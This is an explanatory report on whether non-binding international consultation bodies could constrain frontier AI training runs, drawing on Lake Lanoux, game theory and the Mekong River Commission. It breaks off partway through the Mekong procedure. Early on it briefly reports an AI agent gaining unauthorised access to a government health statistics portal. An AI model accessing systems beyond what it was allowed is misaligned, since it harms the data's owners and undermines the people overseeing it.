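# Whether non-binding international consultation bodies can constrain unilateral frontier AI training runs

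## What consultation bodies and frontier training runs are

A consultation body is an international or regional forum that may discuss a planned act and give an opinion on it, but cannot forbid it. In some river commissions, for example, a state that wants to build a dam brings its plans to its neighbours and hears their objections, but may then build anyway. It is an open question whether such a body could constrain a frontier training run, which is the computation that produces or substantially improves one of the most capable AI models of its time.

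One company or one government decides on a frontier training run, but the people who bear its risks may live elsewhere. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, describe these risks as global externalities, meaning harms to people outside the country where the AI is developed. A model that helps someone design a dangerous chemical or write malicious code can help an attacker in any country harm a target in any other. Ho and colleagues conclude that national regulation may fail to manage the risk even inside the state that adopts it. They also expect governments to hesitate to regulate their own developers, because a lead in AI brings geopolitical advantages.

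In September 2026, the Australian prime minister disclosed that an AI agent from the American company OpenAI had gained unauthorised access to Australia's Medicare statistics portal in June, according to the law firm Fladgate's monthly *AI Round-Up* (2026). An agent is a model that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Australia had no formal say in whether OpenAI trained the model behind this one.

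### Notification, consultation and consent

Notification means telling other parties about a planned act, without any duty to discuss it. For example, a company might write to twenty governments that it will start training on 1 March. Prior consultation means discussing the act with affected parties before it begins, without needing their consent. The same company would meet those governments in January, answer their questions and then make its own decision. Under a consent rule, the company cannot lawfully start until someone else agrees, which gives that party a veto. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, contains such a rule. Inspectors would have to approve a run in writing before training could begin, and the treaty's technical body could order a pause later.

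The classic legal case on the difference between having to notify another state and needing its agreement is the Arbitral Tribunal's *Lake Lanoux (France v. Spain)* (1957). France wanted to dam Lake Lanoux, in the Pyrenees, and divert its water through a hydroelectric scheme, returning the water by tunnel to the River Carol before the river reached Spain. An agreement of 1866 obliged France to give Spain prior notice of such works, but Spain argued that France could not build without Spanish agreement. The tribunal ruled against Spain. It reasoned that if the two countries had meant to require agreement, they would not have needed to mention notice, since nobody can agree to works without hearing of them. Requiring agreement would also give Spain a "right of veto" over what France did on its own territory, and the tribunal would accept so large a restriction on sovereignty only on clear and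 convincing evidence.

The tribunal nevertheless found that France and Spain had a legally binding duty to consult each other. It held that sanctions can follow when a state breaks off talks without justification, delays abnormally, ignores the agreed procedure or systematically refuses to consider the other side's proposals. A state that consults in good faith can then lawfully go ahead. Consultation is therefore non-binding in the sense that it creates no legal duty to follow the outcome, even where the duty to consult is itself binding. Lawyers now regard prior notification as a norm of customary international law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty, and *Prior Notification and Water Rights* traces that norm to the Lanoux award. The norm developed around shared rivers, and it is unsettled how far it would apply to a training run.

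The tribunal held that an objection obliges the other side to wait only if that side has promised to. A standstill period, during which the notifying party agrees not to begin, depends on such a promise. France made a limited promise of this kind in November 1955, when it gave a joint commission three months to find a solution and announced that it would then resume its freedom of action.

Spain also worried that France would be physically able to cut off the water once the works were built. In 1957 the Arbitral Tribunal replied that technology had given people many new means of breaking their promises, and that the risk of misuse had not yet led to a rule that states could possess such means only with the authorisation of the states they threatened. The same is broadly true of AI today.

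An act is unilateral when a state or firm carries it out without the agreement of others it affects, even after long talks with them. A training run approved by the developer's own government is still unilateral towards every other country.

### How a training run works

A frontier AI model is a network of simple computing units joined by connections. Training sets the strengths of those connections, called weights, which determine how the model responds to an input. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides training into stages. In pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips in one or more data centres, and it produces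 a "base model" with broad knowledge.

Post-training then refines the base model for use. Developers may train it further on a narrower set of examples, such as medical images. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model receives a reward for good outputs and a penalty for bad ones. The reward can come from human preferences or, where the task has a verifiable answer, as in mathematics or programming, from an automatic check. Developers typically alternate between applying these techniques and testing the model until it meets their specifications. Acquiring the data, labour and computing resources to build a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, by the report's estimate.

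The usual measure of a run's size is the total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. The sum needs four quantities:

total FLOP = number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × seconds of training

Utilisation is the share of a chip's rated speed that the run actually achieves; chips lose time waiting for data and for one another. Take 100,000 chips, each rated at 10^15 FLOP per second (about the speed of Nvidia's H100, a chip introduced in 2022), with utilisation of 40% and 90 days of training. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so:

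100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP

That is a realistic figure for a frontier run of 2025. The research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released that year, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and lists it as the largest run whose size is known. It also estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, a successor one year later would need 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, which would occupy the cluster in the example for about two years. Developers avoid training for that long by also increasing the other terms of the formula, chiefly by using more and faster chips. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training and the rest to these other terms.

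FLOP totals are convenient for rule-makers, and some laws already attach duties to runs above a compute threshold, but they measure danger only roughly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a study of how states could check each other's compliance, describes the size of a run as a proxy for danger that is unlikely to remain sufficient. Part of the reason is how models now improve. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since early 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when people use the model. A consultation body that asked only about pre-training could miss a long course of reinforcement learning on an existing base model, which is also a frontier training run if it produces a substantial improvement at the frontier.

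### Who has legal power over a run

A company that trains a model is subject to the law of the country where it is registered and the law of the country where the data centre is located. A government with legal power over the company or the data centre is a home government, so a single run can have two. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, who mapped the world's public cloud computing for AI, argue that states with AI computing capacity on their territory are likely to be better placed to impose rules than states without it. However, *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, a study of 775 data centre projects outside the United States, found that American companies operate 48% of them by investment value, so American law may also apply to those projects.

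Fewer developers can carry out the very largest runs. The world's biggest AI data centre is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026), and Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity. In many cases, then, the US government will be the home government that matters most.

In June 2026 the United States ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and the company announced the same day that it had to disable both models for all customers. The directive ended on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). No consultation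 body has this kind of power. However, the directive concerned access to finished models and does not prove that Washington controls training. Ten days before the directive, the president had signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which offers developers a voluntary scheme for showing models to the government up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Under the order's text, the scheme cannot be read as authorising a mandatory licence to develop new models.

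A state can also train a model itself, in a military or government laboratory. Its courts and legislature may still have a say, but the executive that would otherwise supervise the run is now the one that wants it. With a private run, a consultation body can try to persuade the company or its home government, which can compel the company. With a state run, it has only the government to persuade. The Lake Lanoux case was somewhere in between. The utility Electricité de France applied to build the works, the French government decided, and Spain dealt with the government.

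Home governments can also limit what outsiders learn. Britain has no major AI developer, and its AI Security Institute tests models under voluntary agreements with companies abroad. The Indian Express article *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* mentions reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until the US had reviewed them. A British minister announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, but said a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

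### Five possible results

A single outcome scale makes it easier to compare the results of consultation in cases as different as a dam and a training run. Suppose a company in country A plans the run calculated above, which would use 100,000 chips for 90 days from 1 March. Countries B and C fear that the model will help people make biological weapons. In January, a consultation body that includes all three countries advises the company not to begin.

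| Result | What happens to the run |
|---|---|
| Stopped | The company gives up the run and does not carry it out later or in another country. |
| Delayed | Training starts on 1 June, otherwise as planned. |
| Modified | Training starts on 1 March, but the company removes biological sequence data from the training set and lets outside experts test the model halfway through. |
| Only disclosed | B and C learn the date, size and location of the run, which they would not otherwise have known. Nothing about the run changes. |
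| Unaffected | The company trains as planned, and B and C learn nothing new. |

Stopping the run is the hardest test, because the company must give up everything it hoped to gain, with no legal duty to do so. It should not be the only test, because a body without a veto exists mainly to find terms on which an act can go ahead with less harm to others. If B and C get the biological data removed, they have constrained the run in the respect that worried them. A change that doesn't address their concern, such as an extra page in a safety document, also counts as "modified" but deserves much less credit.

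*What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) lists what companies could tell the public, or trusted parties such as home governments, before starting a training run: the expected dates, FLOP total and capability of the model; the location of the cluster; the contents of the dataset; the security measures; the plans for monitoring during training; and who will test the model and for how long. The dates and FLOP total are mostly useful as information, but a company could change the dataset, security, monitoring and testing time on advice and still train its model.

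The scale records what happened, but the cause needs separate proof. In the Lake Lanoux dispute, France told Spain in May 1953 that it would return only as much water as Spanish users needed. Spain objected in June, and by January 1954 France had adopted a plan to return all of it. This counts as a modification on the scale, and the timing suggests that the objection helped. But Electricité de France had already proposed full return in its 1950 application, so France may have had its own reasons. Similarly, a company that postpones a training run after a critical opinion may have done so because it was short of chips.

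No body has yet held prior consultation on a training run, so there is no result to place on the scale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review published in April, places international proposals for governing AI computation at the conceptual or early negotiation stage. Talks since then have covered other subjects. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reported in November that the American–Chinese dialogue is to cover rapid warnings about serious incidents and ways to assess models before deployment, when training is already over.

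The available evidence is therefore indirect. Theory gives reasons why an actor might heed advice that nobody can enforce. Case histories about rivers and other subjects record what states and firms did when they had to consult but wanted to proceed. Statistical studies and survey experiments measure whether criticism from abroad changes conduct or opinion. The record of AI companies and governments on voluntary promises is closer to the subject, as are the technical facts about how early outsiders could learn of a training run. The analogies are limited because a dam takes years to build and cannot be moved, whereas a training run can be over in three months and a company with a second data centre can move it.

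## What theory predicts about advice that cannot be enforced

A consultation body can only talk, but talk can still affect a planned action if it changes what the parties expect of each other, what they would lose by refusing, how much they trust their own judgement, or how hard they race. Game theorists and political scientists have modelled all these effects, and their models give fairly exact conditions under which advice should work or fail.

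### Talk without commitment

Economists use the term cheap talk for messages that cost nothing to send, bind nobody and cannot be verified. A company's statement that it will wait until June before training a model is cheap talk unless a contract binds the company or an inspector can check the statement. Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that such messages often matter, because listeners act on them and speakers usually care what listeners do.

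They apply two tests to a statement of intent. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. It is self-committing if the speaker, once believed, has a reason to carry it out. Their easy case is two colleagues, Susan and Roberto, who want to eat together but are driving in separate cars. With two restaurants to choose from, the payoffs are as follows (Susan's comes first in each cell):

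| | Roberto goes to Eatery 1 | Roberto goes to Eatery 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Susan goes to Eatery 1 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Susan goes to Eatery 2 | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

Susan and Roberto want to eat at the same restaurant. If Susan says she is going to Eatery 2, Roberto can believe her, because she would want him to believe it only if she were going, and once he believes it, she wants to go. Talk alone solves their problem, as it does for countries that want a common format for reporting AI accidents and don't much mind which one.

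The prisoner's dilemma is the hard case. Farrell and Rabin present it as a choice between high and low effort in a joint project:

| | Roberto: high effort | Roberto: low effort |
|---|---|---|
| Susan: high effort | 7, 7 | 5, 8 |
| Susan: low effort | 8, 5 | 6, 6 |

Low effort earns Susan and Roberto one point more each, whatever the other does, so both choose it and get 6 instead of 7. A promise of high effort fails both tests because Susan would like Roberto to believe it even if she means to slack, and she gains nothing by keeping it. Two developers face the same problem if each does better by training whether or not the other pauses. Both could promise a consultation body that they will pause, then train anyway.

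That prediction assumes the players meet once and care only about the payoffs in the table. But Farrell and Rabin mention experiments in which people playing for moderate stakes behave as if they want to cooperate, provided the other person does.

Some disputes lie between these extremes. In the stag hunt, two hunters get 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing while the other gets 8. A promise to hunt stag is self-committing, since each wants to hunt stag if the other does. It isn't self-signalling, because a hunter who plans to hunt rabbits also wants the other to hunt stag, which raises his own payoff from 7 to 8. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that such promises carry no information. Farrell and Rabin see the force of his argument but suspect that talk would help a good deal in practice. A developer that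 would gladly pause with its rivals but fears pausing alone has payoffs of this kind. A consultation body has far better prospects with two such developers than with two that would train regardless.

Parties that all want a common rule may still disagree about which one. In the model Farrell presented in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (1987), talk then brings only partial coordination, even when the conflict of interest is small.

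A body also needs facts that only the developer has, such as how dangerous its own staff think a run is. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender who wants the receiver to believe something slightly different from the truth. In equilibrium, the sender reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in, and these ranges get broader as the two sides' interests diverge.

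For example, suppose that the risk of a run is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, that the developer wants the body to believe it is 0.1 lower than it is, and that each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between the body's estimate and the estimate that side wants. The developer can then credibly report only whether the risk is below or above 0.7. The body will take "below" to mean 0.35 on average and "above" to mean 0.85. A developer with a risk of exactly 0.7 would like the body to believe 0.6, which is equally far from both, so it is indifferent between the two reports. The developer prefers to report "below" when the risk is lower than 0.7 and "above" when it is higher. If it wants the body's estimate to be too low by 0.25 or more, the dividing line reaches 1. The developer then reports "below" whatever the risk is, and the body learns nothing.

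A body that relies on companies' own statements should therefore expect vague ones. It can learn more from evidence that outsiders can check, such as test results they can repeat, because such evidence is not cheap talk.

### Reputation and the price of refusing

The legal scholar Andrew Guzman argued in *How International Law Works* (2008) that states often keep agreements even though no authority enforces them. According to a review by the political scientist Thompson, Guzman says they do so because they fear that others will stop cooperating in return (reciprocity) or punish them (retaliation), and that nobody will want them as partners in future (reputation). He puts most weight on reputation.

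The reputational argument comes down to a short inequality. An actor accepts a request only if

c < p × L

where c is the cost of doing what the others ask, p is the chance that they notice a refusal, and L is what the actor would then lose. Suppose that a downstream country asks its neighbour to add a fish passage to a planned dam, at a cost of $40 million. If there is an 80% chance that the dam's lenders notice a refusal, and they would then charge $100 million more in interest, refusing has an expected cost of $80 million. The builder should agree. If the downstream country instead asks its neighbour to give up the dam, which is worth $500 million, the same $80 million will not persuade it. Advice should therefore produce many more modifications than cancellations, even where everybody is watching.

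A consultation body mainly raises p, because a state can't easily refuse unnoticed in front of twenty delegations. It may also raise L. Brewster (2013) describes the conventional view that a dispute settlement body raises the reputational cost of a breach by ruling authoritatively that a state has broken an agreement and publicizing the ruling. A consultation body can publish a critical opinion, but it usually has no breach to announce.

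Guzman's argument is seriously limited here because it concerns a state's reputation for keeping legal obligations. *The limits of reputation on compliance* (Brewster, 2009) distinguishes this from a reputation as a good global citizen. A state that consults in good faith and then goes ahead anyway has kept its obligation to consult, as the Lake Lanoux tribunal held. If it ignores the body's opinion, it risks only its reputation as a good citizen. Reputation therefore gives states a stronger reason to consult than to follow the advice.

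Brewster doubts that L is large even when a state breaks its word. The reputation belongs to the state, but a government makes the decision, and a government with two years left in office may ignore any harm that comes later. Its successor can also repair the damage fairly easily if foreign observers blame the previous leaders rather than the country. The damage may also be limited to one subject. Brewster takes up Downs and Jones's 2002 point that it is unclear what anyone can infer from a breach of a human rights treaty about a state's reliability on other matters. For example, a Green government might break a trade agreement but be more reliable than its predecessor on environmental ones.

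Excluding an unreliable partner, the usual penalty, can also be self-defeating. Brewster gives the example of climate change, where excluding a heavy polluter from future agreements would harm the climate more than the original violation did. Similarly, a forum that expelled a reckless AI developer would lose the member it most needed to hear from.

The political scientist Carcelli, in *Bureaucratic Structure and Compliance with International Agreements*, adds that when a state has several separate bureaucracies, some officials may never feel the pressure to comply. For example, diplomats could bear all the embarrassment of a training run that a defence or industry ministry had decided on.

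On security matters, however, L may be larger than these arguments imply. *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion*, a law article, argues that a state that breaks a security commitment shows a threatening lack of restraint, and that other states respond to this threat as well as to the broken promise. If governments came to see a very large training run as a military threat, a state that ignored their objections could suffer far more than the loss of a few treaty partners.

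Brewster's most awkward objection is that scholars can assess reputational costs only loosely. A theorist can therefore explain any decision afterwards by assuming a suitable L. The inequality has the same problem unless someone estimates c, p and L before the outcome is known.

### Why repetition helps, and a decisive prize does not

The prisoner's dilemma changes if the same players expect to meet again. Suppose Susan and Roberto each play a trigger strategy, giving high effort until the other slacks, then low effort forever. Let T be the payoff from slacking while the other works (8), R the payoff when both work (7) and P the payoff when both slack (6). The discount factor, δ, is the value today of one point in the next round. It is lower for a player who is impatient or thinks the relationship may end soon.

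Working for ever is worth R/(1 − δ). Slacking is worth T in the current round and P in every later one, or T + δP/(1 − δ). Working is at least as good if

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P) = (8 − 7) / (8 − 6) = 0.5

A player with a discount factor of δ = 0.8 gets 35 from working and 32 from slacking, so the player has a reason to keep the promise. With δ = 0.4, the player gets slightly more from slacking (12) than from working (11.7).

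The calculation assumes that each player notices the other's cheating after one round. If detection takes k rounds, the cheater collects T in each and the condition becomes δ^k ≥ 0.5. A four-round delay raises the required δ from 0.5 to 0.84. Early notification shortens this delay, so a body that can only pass on information may stabilize an agreement that would otherwise collapse.

Even in a repeated game, talk isn't proof of good faith. Farrell and Rabin discuss two firms that invite each other to restrict output. Each firm wants its rival to accept whether or not it plans to cooperate itself, so the invitation is not self-signalling. Yet antitrust law discourages competitors from talking about prices, and Farrell and Rabin think that experiments and common sense support the law. The fear that cheap talk will help rivals collude is good evidence that it can help them cooperate.

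A race for a decisive prize weakens the mechanism. If the payoff from cheating rises from 8 to 30 and the other payoffs stay the same, the required δ is 23/24, or about 0.96. Very few governments are that patient. If the winner gets so far ahead that nobody can punish it, it keeps T in every later round, and no discount factor is high enough to deter cheating. The same is true of an actor that merely believes it will get that far ahead.

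Some bargains may hold even without outside enforcement. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a pact in which the state that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in exchange. The pact can be self-enforcing because both sides gain from keeping it. When the rewards for being first are high, however, it prevents a race only if the gap between the two states is neither too small nor too large. A consultation body would be a natural place to negotiate such an exchange, but the state that is behind would be accepting restraint in return for the leader's discoveries, which are much more valuable than advice.

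### Pooled judgement

A developer may also go ahead because it sincerely but wrongly believes that its run is safe. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group in which any member can carry out an act alone and every member wants what is best for everyone. Each member makes its own imperfect estimate of the act's value. The act goes ahead if the most optimistic member thinks it worthwhile, so the group acts too often. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, after the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth.

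If each of N actors has a probability p of wrongly judging a harmful act to be good, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For five developers, each with a 20% chance of wrongly judging a harmful training run to be safe, that gives

1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67%

If all five instead follow the majority, the run goes ahead only when at least three are wrong. The chance that exactly three are wrong is 5.1%, exactly four 0.6% and all five 0.03%, or about 6% in total.

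A non-binding body can hold a vote, but it cannot make the minority follow the result. Suppose that a developer who disagrees with the majority defers to it only half the time. There is a 41% chance that exactly one developer is wrong, and that developer goes ahead in half of those cases, which contributes 20 percentage points. There is a 20% chance that exactly two are wrong, and at least one of them goes ahead in three-quarters of those cases, which contributes 15 points. The majority is wrong in the remaining 6%, which is added in full. The chance that at least one developer wrongly goes ahead is therefore about 42%, so deferring half the time removes less than half of the risk.

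The risk depends on how deference is distributed. If four developers always follow the majority and the fifth never does, the risk is only 22%, because the fifth is wrong 20% of the time and the others are occasionally wrong when it is right. Bostrom and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which four nations agree to accept a vote on a geoengineering project and a fifth wants to vote but will go ahead whatever the result. They think there may be a case for excluding the fifth, partly for fairness and partly to encourage deference. A consultation body that did this would lose its chance to persuade the only member that doesn't already defer.

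These figures depend on the developers making their mistakes independently, and in practice they read the same research and may use the same safety tests. Suppose that in some cases all five rely on the same evidence and reach the same conclusion, which is wrong 20% of the time, and that in the other cases they judge independently:

| How often all five share one judgement | Each acts alone | Dissenters defer half the time | All follow the majority |
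|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 67% | 42% | 6% |
| In half of cases | 44% | 31% | 13% |
| Always | 20% | 20% | 20% |

When developers share the same errors, the unilateralist's curse is weaker, but consultation also does less to correct it. If everyone relies on the same flawed test, a vote adds no information. A body that consults only other developers may therefore be much less useful than one that also consults people with different evidence.

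The other large assumption is that developers have good intentions. A real developer stands to gain money or power from its run. Learning that four rivals think the run is dangerous might correct an honest mistake, but it doesn't remove that incentive. The developer may also suspect, with reason, that its rivals' warnings are self-interested.

Bostrom and colleagues point out that a careful actor could correct for the curse without consulting the others. It would judge how far to trust its own optimism by assuming that everyone else has decided against going ahead, since its optimism matters only in that case. In one version of their model, where a typical error in estimating the action's value is one unit, a lone actor should go ahead whenever its estimate is above zero, but each of four actors should go ahead only if its estimate is at least 1. They doubt that people can do such calculations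 reliably. A consultation body makes the correction easier because it can tell a developer that everyone else has decided against going ahead.

The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse. If five governments each have a veto, and each independently has a 20% chance of wrongly judging a beneficial run to be harmful, they will block it 67% of the time. This is an argument for majority advice over a rule that requires everyone's consent.

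A more basic objection is that mavericks have often been right. Bostrom and colleagues concede that a historical "backtest" might not favour their principle, and they mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers when most colleagues with access to them would presumably have disapproved. The online essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* defends unilateral action in general. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the curse may have done good in the past by offsetting too much deference to authority. Past leaks and heresies are a weak guide to acts whose worst outcome is irreversible and falls on other countries.

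### Information about rivals

Rivals also learn about each other through consultation, which can do harm. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins, then causes a disaster with a probability of 1 minus its safety level. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

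For two teams, the model gives these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The formulas in Armstrong and colleagues' paper only partly support their warning that more information means more danger. Complete ignorance is always safest, but no consultation body can make developers forget what they know about their own work. The relevant choice is therefore between keeping that knowledge private and making it public. Making it public raises the risk in the upper row and lowers it in the lower row.

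When capabilities are private, a team that knows it is weak takes large risks because it fears being behind. When they are public, the leader takes large risks if it sees that a rival is close. Disclosure therefore calms a race if it reveals a wide gap, but speeds it up if the gap is narrow.

In this model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. If k is a state's capability minus its safety level, its chance of beating state j is

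Pr(i wins) = e^(m·k_i) / (e^(m·k_i) + e^(m·k_j))

where m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when m = 1 and an 88% chance when m = 10. In their main example, with enmity at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, public information is safer than private information until m reaches about 6. Above that, it is more dangerous. They conclude that openness helps in the early, uncertain stages of a technology, while secrecy is safer near the finish or when the new technology is a variation on an existing one. Training runs that enlarge on known methods may well be of the latter kind, although nobody can read m off a real race.

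Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with the Cold War. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force already thought that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to build its own missiles. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union only 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible disclosure might have prevented this race. Khrushchev's boast was not credible disclosure, because he wanted the Americans to believe it whether or not it was true. But the race didn't calm down once the United States knew how wide the gap was. The United States did most of its building after that, and went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965.

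Their other examples fit better. The Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957, and President Eisenhower then gave priority to an American programme he had allowed to lag. South Africa assembled nuclear weapons in secret and set off no comparable race. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the model, and the cases do not test it.

A consultation body could try to limit the danger by choosing what to disclose. Both theoretical models concern knowledge of capabilities, and neither covers disclosing only safety measures. A body might ask a developer how it protects its model and who will test it, but not how capable it expects the model to be. Rivals might still be able to infer the model's capabilities from the answers.

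### The managerial view

All these models treat the decision to go ahead as a calculation. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, think this misdescribes most of what governments do. In their view, states rarely break a treaty on purpose. More often they fall short because the text is ambiguous, they lack the money or expertise to carry it out, or the social and economic changes it requires take time. They also point out that governments have too little time to keep recalculating the costs and benefits of every rule. Officials follow rules by habit, and anyone who proposes an outright violation has to work hard to persuade the others.

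On this "managerial" view, talk is the main tool for securing compliance. Through it, the parties clarify what a rule means, learn who needs help and sometimes change what they want. Chayes and Chayes write that in treaty-making, states "explore, redefine, and sometimes discover their interests".

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, lawyers at the US State Department argued that force against the Soviet missiles in Cuba would be lawful only if the Organization of American States approved it. Chayes and Chayes think it would be foolish to say that this advice settled the matter, but they believe the need for approval contributed to President Kennedy's decision to begin with a naval quarantine, which was less dangerous than an air strike.

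The managerial view is difficult to apply to a training run for two reasons. First, by Chayes and Chayes's own account, states need not sign treaties that conflict with their interests, so a good record of compliance may show only that treaties require little beyond what states would have done anyway. Second, a state or firm that means to go ahead regardless is a case of deliberate noncompliance, which they consider infrequent. Their view is more useful when a developer doesn't know what the body is asking for, or would agree to outside testing but has nobody to do it.

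Chayes and Chayes admit that nobody can verify the general level of compliance, though particular cases are easier to judge. Their working assumption is that states tend to comply with agreements, and they consider the opposite assumption, that states break agreements whenever it suits them, equally unprovable as a general claim.

### Predictions that cases can test

| Mechanism | What cases should show if it works | What would count against it |
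|---|---|---|
| Talk without commitment | Parties readily keep to shared procedures, but not to promises to give up an act that pays whatever the others do. | Parties meet once, have nothing else at stake, and still keep costly promises. |
| Reputation | Actors make cheap changes often and cancel projects rarely. They concede more when lenders, customers or allies are watching, and when they expect to deal with the same parties again. | Actors concede as much in secret, or to parties they will never need. |
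| Pooled judgement | An actor reconsiders when it learns that most independent experts disagree, above all if it has little to gain. | A clear majority of independent experts has no effect even on actors with little to gain. |
| Information about rivals | Work speeds up after disclosure of a narrow gap and slows down after disclosure of a wide one. | Disclosure makes no difference, or has the opposite effect. |
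| Managerial process | Actors ignore advice mostly when it is vague, when they lack the means to follow it or when they have had too little time. | Actors that understand the advice and could easily follow it refuse just as often. |

A single case can fit several rows. If a government redesigns a dam after its neighbours object, it may have been protecting its reputation, or it may have learned from the objections that the original design would harm fish. Cases are most informative when the advice was precise, the actor had the means and time to follow it, and following it would have required a large sacrifice. In such cases, the incentive models predict refusal unless someone the actor depended on was watching, whereas the managerial view predicts that refusal will be rare.

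## The Mekong River Commission and the dams it could not veto

Cambodia, Laos, Thailand and Vietnam share the lower Mekong and have belonged to the Mekong River Commission since 1995. A member that wants to dam the main river must consult the other three but does not need their consent. Laos has submitted six dams to this procedure since 2010. These cases are the closest thing to a full test of a regional consultation body, because Laos intended to build the dams, its neighbours objected to several of them, and outside experts gave precise advice that would cost money to follow.

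### How the members gave up their veto

The four countries could once veto each other's projects. In January 1975 they signed a joint declaration under which a state needed the others' formal agreement before it began a project on the river's main channel. According to the Global Environment Facility's *In-Depth Case Study for the Mekong River Basin*, they extended the rule to major tributaries and to diversions of water into other river basins.

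The veto was never really tested. Within months the Khmer Rouge took power in Cambodia and withdrew it from the joint committee that ran the system, and the other three countries set up an interim committee in 1978. Nobody built a dam on the lower mainstream in those years, but the Global Environment Facility attributes this to regional conflict and geopolitics, so the absence of dams is not evidence that a veto would have stopped a determined builder.

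Cambodia asked to rejoin the Mekong committee in 1991, which threatened to bring the old rules back. Thailand used hardly any of the Mekong's dry-season water, but it planned to irrigate its poor north-east with it and to send some to the Chao Phraya basin in central Thailand. It did not want its neighbours to be able to block these schemes. When they proposed in early 1992 to keep the requirement of prior agreement, Thailand cancelled a meeting and cooperation stopped. The United Nations Development Programme, which had invested heavily in the committee, brought the four governments together again in Hong Kong that October.

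The four countries then negotiated for about two years, and the power to review each other's projects was the hardest issue. Thailand wanted a state to notify its neighbours, consult them and if necessary negotiate, without needing their approval. Its delegation also thought these rules would make membership more attractive to China, which controls the upper river. Laos, Cambodia and Vietnam wanted to keep the requirement for prior agreement, and Laos proposed sending unresolved disputes to the International Court of Justice or to binding arbitration, but Thailand refused both.

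In May 1994 Cambodia, Laos and Vietnam met without Thailand and drafted a compromise that Thailand soon accepted. Cambodia and Vietnam gave up the veto over most projects to keep Thailand, then the member with the most ambitious plans, inside the system. In exchange they got a commitment to minimum flows. This mattered to Vietnam because seawater enters the Mekong delta when the river is low, and to Cambodia because the river fills the Tonle Sap lake every wet season. The Global Environment Facility judges that all four governments expected to be far worse off without an agreement.

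Despite the concession, China has never joined the commission. It has been a "dialogue partner" since 1996, which entitles it to attend a special one-day meeting each year. Laos, which had argued for keeping the veto, gained more from its absence than any other member.

### The procedure, step by step

The treaty text in the Mekong River Commission's *1995 Mekong Agreement and Procedures* sorts projects by place and season:

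| Use of the water | Wet season | Dry season |
|---|---|---|
| On a tributary | Notification | Notification |
| On the mainstream, with the water staying in the Mekong basin | Notification | Prior consultation |
| From the mainstream into another river basin | Prior consultation | Agreement of all four members |

A mainstream dam operates all year, including the dry season, so it needs prior consultation. The treaty defines this as "neither a right to veto the use nor unilateral right to use water" without taking the other states' rights into account. Member states can veto only dry-season diversions of mainstream water to another basin, and even these need only prior consultation if all four members confirm that the river has surplus water.

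The members settled the details in 2003, in the Mekong River Commission's *Procedures for Notification, Prior Consultation and Agreement*. A consultation runs as follows:

1. The state that wants to build sends the Commission's secretariat a feasibility study, a schedule and the data that the others need to judge the effects on them.
2. The secretariat checks the documents and passes them on. A six-month period begins when the other members receive them.
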